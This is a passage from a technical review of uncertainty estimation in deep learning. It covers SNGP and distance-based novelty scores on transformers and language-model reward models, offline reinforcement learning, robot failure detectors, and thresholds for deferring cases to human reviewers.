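In practice, transformers normalize the tokens before each attention layer, which limits their size, so the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that for bounded tokens, attention's Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. On ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth close to the fourth root of that number. At that rate,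 a text 16 times as long would have a constant about twice as large, compared with up to four times as large in the worst case.

The residual argument holds only if the constant is below 1, so a finite constant isn't enough. Normalization also loses information. A common version rescales every vector to the same length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical. In most current designs the residual connection carries the original length past the attention layer, but a normalization layer at the end of the network can still remove it.

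One remedy, from Kim and colleagues, is to replace the dot product in the attention formula with a negative squared distance and use the same matrix for queries and keys. This gives a finite bound without any limit on the tokens. However, the bound is about 74 for a single attention head with 1,000 tokens of 64 numbers each and matrices with a spectral norm of 1. Dividing the branch by 74 would satisfy the residual condition but leave the block close to the identity map.

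The difficulty grows with depth. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a guaranteed upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances. With a limit of 10, a 145-million-parameter model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴.

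That limit is the product of every layer's worst case, and the network operated far below it. On one large batch of text, the network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. So the constraint did affect the network, even though the guarantee was useless. The guarantee was also only an upper limit, which cannot prevent collapse.

### SNGP on transformers

In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) report the most striking failure of SNGP on a transformer. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 76.6% with an ordinary output layer and 32.2% with SNGP. Even on the training images, SNGP's accuracy stalled at about 42%.

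Mühlematter and colleagues blame the unbounded Lipschitz constant of attention. The unbounded constant explains why SNGP loses its guarantee, but not why the network fails to train, since the ordinary transformer has the same attention and trains well. They also got similar results when they normalized only the layers that process each token separately.

The spectral norm bound of 0.95 is a more likely cause. If pretraining left a matrix with a largest singular value of 5, the bound multiplies the whole matrix by 0.19, and it shrinks matrices in many layers at once. Liu and colleagues used a much looser bound of 6 for photographs. Repeating the test with that bound would show how much of the failure comes from damage to the pretrained weights.

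The older results on language models are mixed. Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, tested it on BERT as well as on convolutional networks, contrary to what Mühlematter and colleagues say. On BERT, it detected unfamiliar requests about as well as an ensemble. Two studies from 2022 that Mühlematter and colleagues cite had much worse results. In one, SNGP on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, scored 56.43 on a measure of selective prediction, compared with 6.08 for the baseline (lower is better). In the other, SNGP labelled only 22% of Danish words correctly, while an older recurrent network labelled 93% correctly. Both tasks require a label for every word, whereas Liu and colleagues classified whole requests, so the task may explain part of the difference.

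Restoring the Lipschitz condition through the architecture has also lowered accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, Mühlematter and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.1% for an ordinary vision transformer, compared with 74.1% for one with Kim and colleagues' attention and 74.3% for LRFormer, another Lipschitz design. The constrained models had lower calibration errors (0.065 and 0.053, compared with 0.139), but a well-calibrated model can still make many more mistakes.

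### Distance scores on pretrained vision features

Scores fitted after training avoid these problems because they leave the network unchanged. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared Mahalanobis scores across many pretrained vision transformers in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They fitted class means and a shared covariance matrix to ImageNet features, then tested the scores on five sets of novel images. The table gives the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and random guessing would give 95%.

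| Network and labelled training data | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, features rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 56.5% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 53.7% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Larger ViT, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 44.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 55.2% | 41.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
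| CLIP, 12,000 classes then ImageNet | 49.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% | 27.8% |
| Average of 12 networks | 52.7% | 40.1% | 37.2% | 36.0% |

CLIP was first trained to match images with captions. Distance clearly beats softmax confidence here, unlike in some of the smaller networks in earlier sections. But the choice of network matters more than the choice of distance score. The plain Mahalanobis score ranges from 25.3% to 45.7% across networks, while rescaling the features improves its average by only 1.2 points.

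More pretraining data usually improves detection, but an extra stage of training on ImageNet-21k raised the false positive rate of EVA02, another vision transformer, from 37.6% to 40.8%. Accuracy on familiar images is also a poor guide to detection performance. Some networks differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points without a matching difference in detection.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) propose rescaling each feature vector to length 1. They found that feature lengths vary greatly, which violates the assumption that features are normally distributed, and they report consistent improvements across 44 models. Janiak and colleagues' results are less uniform, since rescaling made both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k worse. They therefore divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. A vector of length 4 keeps its length when β is 0, shrinks to 2 when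 β is 0.5, and to 1 when β is 1. The best value of β varied widely between networks and novel datasets.

β can be chosen without novel images by using the product of two properties of the familiar features: the number of directions in which nearby features vary, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Choosing β this way lowered the average false positive rate from 37.2% to 35.3%. The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Across networks, a lower product went with better detection, but the rule selects the highest product for some networks and the lowest for others.

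The last training step for every network in the table was on ImageNet. For two networks without that step, the plain Mahalanobis score did much worse, and the relative score, which subtracts a background distance, recovered most of the lost performance. Features from broad pretraining vary in many ways unrelated to the classes in the reference set, so there is more background to subtract.

### Which score suits which network?

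In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 out-of-distribution detection scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four datasets as familiar data and sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's features. They used statistical tests on the rankings to identify groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the top-ranked score.

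| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Scores from class probabilities | Scores from class probabilities |
| Near novelty | Energy, highest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle novelty | Energy, scores based on class directions or boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far novelty | Scores based on class directions, boundaries or neighbours | Mainly scores based on the residual |

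Like NECO, reconstruction and residual scores use the main directions of variation in the training features, but they measure the size of the part of a feature vector that lies outside those directions. Their success suggests that a fine-tuned transformer retains some information about novelty in directions that the classes barely use. This fits measurements showing less neural collapse in the transformers than in VGG-13. On an index of misalignment between class means and output weights, the transformers scored 0.85 to 1.27 and VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13.

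The comparison changes the architecture and the pretraining together, so it can't show which of them favours residual scores. Pretraining did not change the earlier finding that a score can be good at spotting novelty but poor at spotting mistakes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a model to predict a shortlist of good scores from measures of neural collapse alone. When trained on VGG-13 networks and tested on ResNet-18 networks, it cut the loss from choosing a suboptimal score by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Someone with a pretrained model therefore still needs examples of plausible novel inputs to choose a score.

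### Does pretrained uncertainty transfer?

A more ambitious aim is a pretrained model whose uncertainty score also works on new tasks. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them on images of birds, cars and products for sale online, without further training. Since the model has no labels for these classes, they looked up each image's nearest neighbour in feature space and counted the image as correct if both belonged to the same class. A good uncertainty score is higher for incorrect images than for correct ones.

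The best two methods had AUROCs of 0.569 and 0.568, only slightly better than guessing. One learns a probability distribution over features, and the other has a small extra network that predicts the classification loss. A ResNet-50 trained on the target classes reached 0.68 with ordinary softmax entropy.

SNGP and ensembles did not match them, but the test was not fair to either method. SNGP's score was the entropy over ImageNet classes, not the variance that measures distance. The ensemble's members shared one feature extractor and differed only in their output layers. Distance to ImageNet might not have helped anyway, because it could show that a collection of bird photographs is unusual without showing which birds the model confuses. Yang and colleagues' frozen DINOv2 had a similar weakness with new types of tissue.

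### Language models

A density or distance score needs one feature vector per input, but a language model produces a vector for every token at every layer. A common choice is the last layer's vector at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, so a few thousand fine-tuning examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably.

A Gaussian process output layer avoids inverting that matrix. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection*, Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues (2024) put SNGP output layers on BERT-large and on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The models classified 2,356 short texts from websites as manipulative or normal. Adding the uncertainty estimate did not reduce performance, which shows that the output layer is practical at this size. The experiment provides little evidence about novelty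 detection, because both kinds of text came from the same collection.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, provide a more useful test because their score decides which cases to hand over. They built a reward model, which predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. The system works as follows:

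1. Llama-3.1-8B reads the prompt and both responses, and its vector at the last token becomes the features.
2. A random-feature layer, as in SNGP, turns the features into a preference. Spectral normalization applies to one linear layer in each transformer block.
3. After two epochs on 6,766 pairs of responses, a third pass with frozen weights computes the covariance matrix Σ.
4. The uncertainty is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where φ is the vector of random features and λ is a scaling factor. If u exceeds a threshold, the system asks DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but much slower model, to judge the pair.

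The score leaves out how close the two responses are. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can't help much if people disagree about a pair. This is the earlier case in which only epistemic uncertainty justifies deferral.

SNGP did not harm the reward model as it had the vision transformer. With SNGP, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on the harder RM-Bench, compared with 87.7% and 68.7% with an ordinary output layer. The next table shows accuracy after handing over either the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random pairs.

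| Test | Pairs handed over | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of pairs to the judge achieved 38% of the improvement available from it. On RM-Bench, sending 10.7% achieved only 18%. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. Even so, selecting pairs by uncertainty reached 89.2% accuracy on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

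The main gap in the evaluation is that Xu and colleagues compare their score with random selection but not with the reward model's ordinary confidence, which takes no extra computation. The results therefore show that the score finds pairs the reward model gets wrong, but not that distance is the reason. When they used the system to train a chatbot, the gains were small. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the chatbot's win rate on one benchmark was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random selection and 28.1% without the judge.

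Comparing pairs also exposes a problem with ensembles of ordinary reward models, which score each response separately. Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. The models differ by 5 on each response, yet both score the first response 1 point higher. Preference data cannot determine the overall level of the scores, so this disagreement doesn't indicate uncertainty.

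The Laplace approximation is another option for fine-tuned language models. It is often combined with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. For a 768 by 768 matrix, rank 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Bayes-LoRA fits a normal distribution around these trained numbers. On film reviews classified by BERT, Mühlematter and colleagues found that its uncertainty was comparable to an ensemble's but its accuracy was lower. It is not a single-pass estimator, since it drew 512 samples per review, which took about 250 milliseconds. Applying the approximation only to the last layer would avoid the repeated passes, and this restriction did little harm in Wilson and colleagues' GPT-2 test.

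### Are ensembles still the right standard?

The disagreement within an ensemble may shrink as its members get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains this by analogy with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their disagreement, measured by the difference in entropies as before, is 1 bit. If we average the first two networks and the last two, both pairs predict 50/50, so the disagreement between pairs is zero, even though the networks within each pair still disagree by 1 bit.

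As random groups grow, their average predictions converge, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero. Kirsch proposes that a wide network behaves like a large group because it averages over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then show little disagreement, even on novel inputs.

The evidence for shrinking disagreement is better than the evidence for this explanation:

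- Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Disagreement on house numbers fell as the groups grew, and novelty detection slowly got worse. Some of that decline may come from having only two predictions left to compare.
- Ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST disagreed less as the networks became wider, on both digits and clothing. But the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly, because the ranking of inputs survived even though the scores shrank.
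- From a single wide network, Kirsch extracted ten smaller ones by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their disagreement was close to that of a real ensemble. The selection process rewarded diversity, however, so it may have created some of the differences it found.
- In large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch removed the final averaging over image regions and treated each region's prediction as a member. For the ResNets, disagreement between regions helped to identify errors, but calibration got worse. Regions can also disagree simply because the object fills only part of the picture.

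Kirsch also points to a theory of infinitely wide networks, but overstates it in claiming that all ensemble members converge to the same function. Infinitely wide networks share the same kernel, but each starts from a different random function, and some of that difference normally remains on inputs away from the training data.

Pretraining also lowers disagreement, because ensemble members usually start from the same weights. Mühlematter and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with 16-member ensembles of ViT-B/32. The last two columns give the AUROC for novelty detection with softmax confidence.

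| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| One network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, all weights fine-tuned | 79.8% | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| Ensemble with LoRA | 82.5% | 0.821 | 0.899 |

The ordinary ensemble was slightly worse than one of its members at detecting house numbers, and a single LoRA network beat the ensemble on both novel datasets. Freezing the pretrained weights probably preserved features that full fine-tuning damaged. The LoRA ensemble's members also varied more, because each started from different random matrices, and the LoRA ensemble had about one-fourteenth as many parameters as the ordinary one.

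For fine-tuned transformers, then, matching an ordinary ensemble can be a low bar. A better comparison would include a LoRA ensemble and a single LoRA network. Kirsch's results also suggest that a threshold chosen for an ensemble's disagreement could miss most novel inputs after the ensemble is upgraded to larger networks, even if disagreement ranks inputs just as well as before.

### Which model sizes have researchers tested?

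Most of the vision transformer results in this section come from networks with roughly 90 to 300 million parameters. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work that found very accurate uncertainty estimates on familiar data for vision transformers with up to 22 billion parameters, but they note that the estimates get worse on unfamiliar data. The SNGP results for language models cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

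Neither Xu and colleagues nor Muñoz and colleagues compared SNGP with a full ensemble at that size. Both groups tested only choices between two options, while people mostly use language models for open-ended answers. Kirsch's experiments include no language models, so it is still an open question whether disagreement shrinks in them as it does in image classifiers.

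## Do these estimators work in reinforcement learning and control?

Distance-based scores can detect unfamiliar states and actions in small simulated tasks, and on robots they can warn of failure with almost no extra computation. There is little evidence that they do this better than ensembles. The main comparison that uses features from the network choosing the actions covers only three toy tasks. Larger comparisons measure distances between raw states or between features from an untrained network, and the main robot study does not include an ensemble of networks.

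### What an agent adds

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. Many agents learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking a in s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, often 0.99. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′.

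A car that steers slightly wrong gets a view further from its training data, where its next error is likely to be larger. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In Q-learning, the training target also changes as the network learns, because it depends on the network's own estimates. The target uses the maximum estimated value over the next actions, which favours any action whose value the network overestimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, if Q is 10 too high for an unfamiliar action that looks best, the target one step earlier rises by 9.9, and the target 50 steps earlier can still be about 6 too high.

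The features may also keep only what predicts reward. If nearly all rewards are zero, a network can do well by predicting zero everywhere, which doesn't require distinguishing states. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent whose features collapsed in a version of Pong with sparse rewards. The agent made progress only after the features recovered.

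*DR3* (2021) links this loss of rank to training on moving targets and describes it as absent in supervised learning. The second claim is too strong, because Yang and colleagues also found very low rank in ordinary classifiers, although the two papers measure rank differently. Low rank makes feature collapse more likely because dissimilar states can end up with similar features, as the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, but low rank alone doesn't show that collapse has occurred.

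### A comparison on three small tasks

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compares four uncertainty estimators in agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-jointed arm and land a spacecraft. Two of them are dropout with 80 forward passes and an ensemble of 80 networks. The other two, which need only a single pass, are deep kernel learning with inducing points, as in DUE, and an evidential network that uses feature densities, as in PostNet. All four use the same small encoders of two or three layers.

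To test novelty detection, the researchers replaced every state with random noise. Over five training runs, the kernel and evidential agents detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The test is easy, though, because a simple range check on the pole's angle would catch about 79% of the noise states. A pole-balancing episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds that limit about 79% of the time. The ensemble's failure is therefore more informative than the single-pass methods' success.

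Charpentier and colleagues also prove that both single-pass scores become high when a state moves far enough outward along almost any ray. The result doesn't rule out feature collapse. In the two-class example, the extractor that keeps only x₁ meets the theorem's conditions, because x₁ changes along almost every ray, yet it discards x₂.

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent gains experience, but it fell only for the evidential agent. For the other three agents, it rose or failed to settle. The kernel agent detected noise well, but its uncertainty did not reliably indicate how much it had learned.

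Epistemic uncertainty can also guide exploration. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries the unfamiliar action about 31% of the time. If experience confirms the value of 0.5 and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.1, that share falls to about 0.02%.

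In every agent that separated the two kinds of uncertainty, sampling from the epistemic distribution led to faster learning than sampling from the aleatoric one. Those agents included dropout and the ensemble, so the result doesn't favor single-pass methods. Feature collapse would do lasting harm here, because an agent that gives a new state the features of a well-known one has no incentive to explore it and may never collect the data that would separate the two states.

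### Penalties in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded experience, so the agent cannot try an action it has overestimated and correct the estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to subtract a measure of epistemic uncertainty from Q so that the agent is less likely to choose unfamiliar actions.

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measures uncertainty by the distance from a state-action pair to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. It calculates these distances in the features of an untrained network with random weights, residual connections and spectral normalization. It avoids the Q-network's features because they have many dimensions and the training objective may discard differences between data points. Those features also change during training, which would make a stored search index useless.

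The random network has fewer than ten outputs, while Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state variables and 3 action variables. The network therefore can't be bi-Lipschitz on Hopper's inputs, and the residual-block guarantee doesn't apply. But no training objective makes it discard information that doesn't predict reward, so its collisions should be less systematic than those of a trained network.

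Zhang and colleagues first tested their distance score on a toy dataset with actions clustered around −1 and 1. An ensemble detected unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions, while the distance score was high everywhere away from the data. They report that DUE also failed and attribute this to its Gaussian output. That explanation is doubtful, because DUE's variance depends on where the inputs lie, and its inducing points can cover two clusters. They also added noise to recorded actions from two Hopper datasets. The distance score rose noticeably at a noise scale of 0.1, whereas dropout's uncertainty barely changed at any scale and the ensemble did not detect small changes.

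The full DARL method learns a distribution of future rewards and discards more of the high end of that distribution when the distance is large. It had the highest average score on 12 of 15 standard simulated datasets, but the comparison includes no method that uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. DARL also trains several critics, the networks that estimate future reward.

The omission matters because Q-ensembles can perform well. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) found that adding more Q-networks and using their lowest estimate was enough to substantially outperform earlier methods. Encouraging the networks to differ then cut the number needed to as little as a tenth. Without this encouragement, the networks may be too similar, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports of one early design.

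### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward, and then practise inside it. The agent will exploit the model's errors unless something discourages it. *MOPO* (2020) therefore lowers each predicted reward r̂:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is the largest noise level predicted by any model in an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the extremes of a similar penalty. The planner finds routes that work only in the faulty model if there is no penalty, while an infinite penalty makes it ignore reward and stay near the data, which amounts to imitation if the data came from an expert.

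Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, replace u with the logarithm of 1 plus a nearest-neighbour distance. They compare the state, the action and the predicted next state with recorded transitions. To test the score, they did the following for each of 15 datasets:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models, then train a policy inside it without any penalty.
2. Start from 100 recorded states and let the policy run for 100 steps in the model, which gives 10,000 predicted transitions.
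3. Replay each state and action in the real simulator and measure the error in the predicted next state.
4. Correlate the error with each uncertainty score.

The table shows their average rank correlations, where 1 means the score orders the errors perfectly. They tested distance without the next state on only six datasets, so the last column gives every score's average on those six.

| Score | All 15 datasets | Six datasets |
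|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, largest predicted noise | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Ensemble, largest disagreement | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distance of state and action | Not tested | 0.63 |
| Distance of state, action and next state | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Distance beats the ensemble only when it includes the predicted next state. Without the next state, distance does worse than either ensemble score. The advantage seems to come from checking whether the prediction looks like a real transition rather than from measuring how far the input is from the data. Some of the correlation between distance and error is also built in, because a very wrong next state increases both.

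The score still improved the agents. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, it raised MOPO's average from 59.7 to 69.3. For MOBILE, the strongest of the four methods that Qiao and colleagues modified, the average rose only from 85.6 to 88.2. They keep the ensemble for predicting the next state, so their method still requires training several networks. They also measure distance between physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. With camera images, the same approach would have the problems of pixel distance.

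Other results cast doubt on whether a planner needs distance at all. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that successful penalties track the model's error more closely than they track the shift away from the data, and can be low far from the data. This makes sense if the dynamics are simple enough for the model to extrapolate. *Distance-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that Q-functions are accurate inside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of weighted averages of training points. In DARL's toy dataset, an action of 0 lies inside the hull but far from both clusters. Penalizing that action is wise because the reward jumps from −1 to 1 there, but it would be needlessly cautious if the reward changed smoothly.

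### Predicting where cars will go

Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) applied SNGP to driving data in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*. Their network takes a top-down map of the scene as input and chooses a vehicle's path for the next six seconds from several hundred candidates. They trained it first to identify the paths that stay on the road, then to predict the path the vehicle took. They used the distribution over output weights from the first task as the prior for the second.

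The table shows the log loss on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Lower is better.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Ordinary, pretrained on the road task | SNGP | SNGP with road prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| 10% | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 1% | 5.23 | 5.52 | 5.48 | 4.40 |

With 10% of the data, most of the improvement came from SNGP. With 1%, SNGP alone was worse than the ordinary network, and the improvement came from the prior. When Schlauch and colleagues trained on Boston and tested on Singapore, the loss was 3.88 for the ordinary network, 3.58 for SNGP and 3.52 for SNGP with the prior.

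The better predictions in an unfamiliar city are useful, but the study doesn't report whether SNGP's uncertainty rose there. A car would need that rise as a signal to slow down or hand over control. The study also doesn't compare SNGP with an ensemble.

### Warning of robot failures

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *SAFE* (2025), a detector calculates a failure score from such a model's internal features as the robot works. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a human takes over.

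SAFE's detector learns from recorded successes and failures, but failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use only the data on which the developer fine-tuned the robot's model. They combine two scores:

- The feature score is the Mahalanobis distance from the last-layer features to the training features. The model plans a sequence of actions, so the method calculates a separate distance for each position in the sequence and takes the largest.
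- The consistency score compares each new plan with the unexecuted part of the previous one. Large, persistent differences suggest that the robot is behaving erratically.

These models refine random noise into actions, so the same camera image can produce different features. Seligmann and colleagues therefore adapt the feature score by calculating the features from one fixed noise sample. The choice of sample can matter. On one kitchen task, the 95% confidence interval over three runs was 0.41 to 0.82.

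The experiments tested two models, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion, on six real tasks with about 80 attempts each and on a large simulated benchmark. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures and few of its alarms are false. Random guessing would score the share of attempts that fail, which differs between columns, so scores should not be compared across columns. The first column averages the 12 combinations of model and real task.

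| Score | Action samples per step | Real tasks | Simulation, X-VLA | Simulation, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled actions (ACE) | 32 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Model's loss on its own action (Diff) | 32 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Agreement between successive samples (STAC) | 32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Feature distance | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Plan consistency | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
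| Feature distance or plan consistency | 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Feature distance is about as good as the sampling methods and takes far less computation. Together, the two new scores added 2.2% to X-VLA's response time and 1.3% to π0.5's. But plan consistency, which doesn't measure distance to the training data, had the higher average of the two in every column and also beat their combination.

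Feature distance is worth including because it often gives an earlier warning and does better when a robot smoothly repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. Neither score is likely to catch a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, because its features and actions can both look normal.

Sampling 32 actions from one model is not a substitute for an ensemble. The samples may differ because there are several good ways to pick up a cup, while separately trained networks can also disagree about which actions work. Training several models of this size would take a lot of computation, which may be why there is no comparison with an ensemble.

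Since novelty and failure don't always coincide, some newer detectors use novelty as one input among several. *VLA-Scope* (2026) trains a logistic regression to predict whether a robot's attempt will fail. Its inputs are a novelty category for the first image and instruction, and summaries of the robot's features and actions.

### One alarm rate per step, another per episode

A false alarm rate that looks low per step can be very high per episode. Suppose an alarm goes off by mistake on 1% of steps, independently. A 200-step episode then has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing without a false alarm, so the alarm interrupts 87% of episodes. To interrupt only 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,900.

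The false-alarm rate per step does not determine the rate per episode, because successive steps are rarely independent. Camera views and joint positions change gradually. With a rate of 1% per step and 200 steps per episode, a score that changes only every 20 steps gives each episode ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the alarm interrupts 9.6% of episodes. If the score stays the same throughout each episode, the alarm interrupts 1%. Dependence can also interrupt more episodes than independent steps would. The average is two false alarms per episode, and if every episode had exactly two, the alarm would interrupt them all.

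Smoothing removes brief spikes but delays the warning. The plan-consistency score keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after a sudden, lasting jump it takes seven steps to move more than halfway to the new level. The feature score needs no smoothing.

Conformal prediction avoids the need to model the dependence by treating each episode as a single observation. With a constant threshold, it works like this:

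1. Set aside n successful episodes that played no part in building the detector.
2. Record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest, and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new successful episode from the same conditions then has a probability of at most α of causing an alarm, no matter how its steps depend on one another. With 39 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 38th value. With fewer than 19 episodes, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. If two detectors each have a 5% limit and either can raise the alarm, the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%.

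If scores normally peak when the robot grasps something, a constant threshold can be too high for parts of the task where scores are usually low. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses δ_t = μ_t + q_α, where μ_t is the usual score at time t and q_α is a margin calculated from whole successful episodes. *FailureSpot* (2026) also varies its threshold over time. Time-varying thresholds require episodes to follow a similar timetable, so Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for their drawer task because its length varies too much.

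The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures or late warnings. That is why *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) makes detecting a failure before it happens part of the task.

It also no longer holds when conditions change, for example when new lighting raises the scores of successful and failed attempts alike. *SAFECAST* addresses this by adding attempts with altered images and instructions to both the training and the calibration data. If the successful attempts it adds have higher scores, calibration raises the threshold. That reduces false alarms in the new conditions, but the detector misses more failures unless the extra training also helps it tell failures from successes.

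## How well do they decide which cases to hand over?

When new cases resemble the training data, handing the most uncertain ones to a human usually removes a large share of the model's errors. A single-pass estimator did this better than an ensemble in one medical test, but ensembles did better in two larger comparisons. On data from another country or clinic, the benefit can shrink or disappear for both methods. A method that detects unfamiliar cases well can still be poor at choosing which cases to hand over, because most errors may occur on familiar ones.

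### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into a deferral rule, the operator needs a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in training:

1. Run the model on these cases. Record each uncertainty score and whether the prediction was right.
2. Sort the cases by score.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the coverage and the error rate among the cases the model keeps. Plotting one against the other gives a curve of error against coverage.
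4. Choose a point on the curve.

If reviewers can handle 20% of the cases, the operator sets the threshold at the uncertainty score that 20% of the held-out cases exceed. If the operator wants an error rate of at most 2%, they choose the threshold that leaves the most cases to the model while meeting that target. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes both ways of choosing a threshold for eye screening. A random score gives a flat curve of error rate against the share of cases handed over, because handing over cases at random doesn't change the expected error rate on the rest.

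A review budget is easier to meet than an error target. The operator can count the cases above the threshold without knowing the right answers, and can move the threshold if reviewers have too much to do. Checking an error target requires labels, and the estimate is often based on very few errors. Among 1,000 kept cases, a 10% error rate means about 100 errors, and that count typically varies by 9 or 10 by chance. A 1% error rate means about 10 errors, and the count varies by about 3, or nearly a third. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) also reports larger relative deviations at lower error levels when thresholds chosen on one set of questions were applied to another.

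Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a formula for the accuracy of the model and its reviewers together:

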